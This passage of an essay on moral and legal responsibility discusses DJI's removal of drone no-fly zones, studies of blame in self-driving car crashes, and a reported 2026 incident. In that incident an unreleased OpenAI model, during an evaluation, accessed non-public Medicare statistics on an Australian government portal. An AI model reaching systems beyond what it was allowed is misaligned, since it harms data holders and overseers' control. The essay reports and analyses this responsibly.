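Critics pointed to the timing, because a DJI drone had just hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S* noted that the authorities were still looking for the drone's operator. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) asked whether some pilots can be trusted to follow the rules. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* stressed that anyone can go to a shop and buy a model that soldiers in Ukraine use for reconnaissance and bombing.

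The collision happened on 9 January, before DJI lifted the blocks, so it is weaker evidence against lifting them than it seems. Prosecutors charged the operator, not DJI, and he agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour. His lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofencing and it had failed. If so, the case illustrates the danger of trusting a safeguard too much, which is a reason for companies to tell users clearly when they withdraw one.

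DJI was right that the law makes operators responsible for checking where they may fly, but the company may still bear some moral responsibility. Manufacturers can often argue that a missing safeguard was not feasible, but DJI had run this one for more than a decade. Its best defence is that the blocks also stopped people who had permission to fly, such as a crew inspecting a power plant, and that public authorities have a better claim than a private company to decide who may fly where. This defence would justify an override for authorised pilots more clearly than it justifies letting every pilot dismiss a warning and fly.

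### An AI agent with no outside user

DJI could pass responsibility to its customers, but OpenAI had nobody to pass it to when one of its unreleased models opened non-public files on an Australian government portal in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that on 18 June, during an evaluation by OpenAI, the model accessed statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The company said that no personal health records were involved. It learned of the incident in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

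On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised before a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the breach "should not have happened" and the company should have handled its response better, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email.

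OpenAI built the model, chose the test and set the task, so it was designer, deployer and user at once. No customer had given a reckless order or switched off a safeguard, so the usual dispute over how to divide responsibility between maker and user could not arise.

The access and the late notice should be judged separately. Kwon called the access accidental, so whether OpenAI deserves blame for it depends on what the company should have foreseen when it set up the test. OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of its models, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. This shows that the precaution was feasible by October, but not that the company should have known in June that it was needed. The late notice is easier to judge, because once OpenAI knew about the incident it had control, knowledge and freedom, yet it took weeks to tell the people affected. The company would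 deserve blame for that delay even if nobody could have predicted the access.

OpenAI's public admission of responsibility does not settle any legal question. The Australian government was still considering whether the company had broken the law and whether to make AI companies report such incidents, a requirement OpenAI said it would welcome. Even a law like the European directive would probably have given the government no claim to compensation, since only natural persons can seek it under the directive and the harm was not of a kind the directive covers.

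### Whom people blame

The law can also differ from what ordinary people think about who is responsible. Psychologists usually study people's views by asking them to read about an imaginary crash and say how responsible each party is.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (2019), McManus and Rutchick asked people about fatal crashes in self-driving cars and varied the technology, including who had chosen how the car would behave when lives were at stake. People held the car's buyer more or less responsible depending on these features. McManus and Rutchick conclude that these judgments depend on whether someone made the choice (agency) and whether they actively did something (commission). This suggests that a passenger who sets Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob to "egoistic" would attract blame that a passenger with a factory setting would not.

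Edmond Awad and his co-authors (2020) studied how people assign blame when a human and a machine share the driving of a car, with one as the main driver and the other able to step in. In some of the study's stories, only one driver made a mistake before the car killed a pedestrian, and participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it, and participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. The study had almost 5,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

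The faulty map update resembles these last stories in that the son and the van each make a mistake. He orders 90, and the van fails to refuse. Going by Awad's results, people would concentrate on the son and pay too little attention to the van. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame, even if he had little control, and this protects the technology and its manufacturer.

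People may blame users who had no control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024) describes seven experiments, with more than 2,600 participants in total, that compared someone in her own driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them was driving when the vehicle injured a pedestrian. Participants held the people in the driverless vehicles more responsible than the taxi passenger. They did not think these people had more control, but expected them to have foreseen what might happen if they used such a vehicle.

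Manufacturers can also attract too much blame. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and his co-authors published three experiments about crashes in which another vehicle was at fault. Participants held the maker of the blameless car more liable if the car was self-driving than if it was an ordinary car. The self-driving car caught their attention, and they could more easily imagine how it could have avoided the collision.

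The situations in these studies differ, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Awad's participants reduced the machine's share of the blame only when a human in the same car had also made a mistake, and in De Freitas's experiments nobody in the self-driving car had made one. People may blame the company mainly when no user has done anything obviously wrong, as they did in the Australian case. In the hospital example, the owner has behaved well and anybody can imagine the van going faster. If the same pattern holds for refusals, most people would blame the manufacturer.

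### What these judgments are worth

An experiment of this kind shows whom people blame, but those people could be wrong. Even if three quarters of a sample blamed the taxi passenger, that would not make her guilty. The results can still bear, in a few ways, on who ought to be responsible.

Studies of public judgment can show which conditions people already apply when they assign blame. McManus and Rutchick's participants seem to care about choice and action, as philosophers do. This modestly supports the philosophical account, because a theory of blame that nobody recognised would probably describe something other than blame.

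Studies of how people assign blame can also expose mistakes. It is hard to think of a reason to blame a machine less merely because a human also made an error. The human's error does not make the machine's less dangerous, and blaming one does not require blaming the other less. The extra blame that people assign to occupants of driverless cars is more debatable. Someone who buys such a car has perhaps chosen a risk that other people bear, but a robotaxi passenger has done little more than an ordinary taxi passenger, who also does not control the car.

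The weight public opinion deserves depends partly on the dispute that Oimann and Tollon describe. If people must already be responsible before others may hold them responsible, public blame is at most a clue to who is responsible. It counts for more if the practice of holding people responsible is what makes them responsible. Even then, a reaction that people would give up after comparing two cases side by side is a poor guide to that practice.

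The results are of more practical use to legislators. Awad and his co-authors warn that if juries set the standards for shared control, they may put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their machines. Britain's Act avoids part of this danger by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution in advance, even if the public might want to blame her. The European directive avoids another part because a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured cyclist by blaming a careless user.

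All these experiments concern crashes, and people might react differently to a car's refusal to speed. A crash has a visible victim, but pedestrians saved by the speed rule never learn they were in danger, so people who read about the husband's death would see the harm the rule did and not the lives it saved. Researchers could test for this effect by telling half of the participants how many pedestrians the rule saves each year and comparing how much each group blames the manufacturer.
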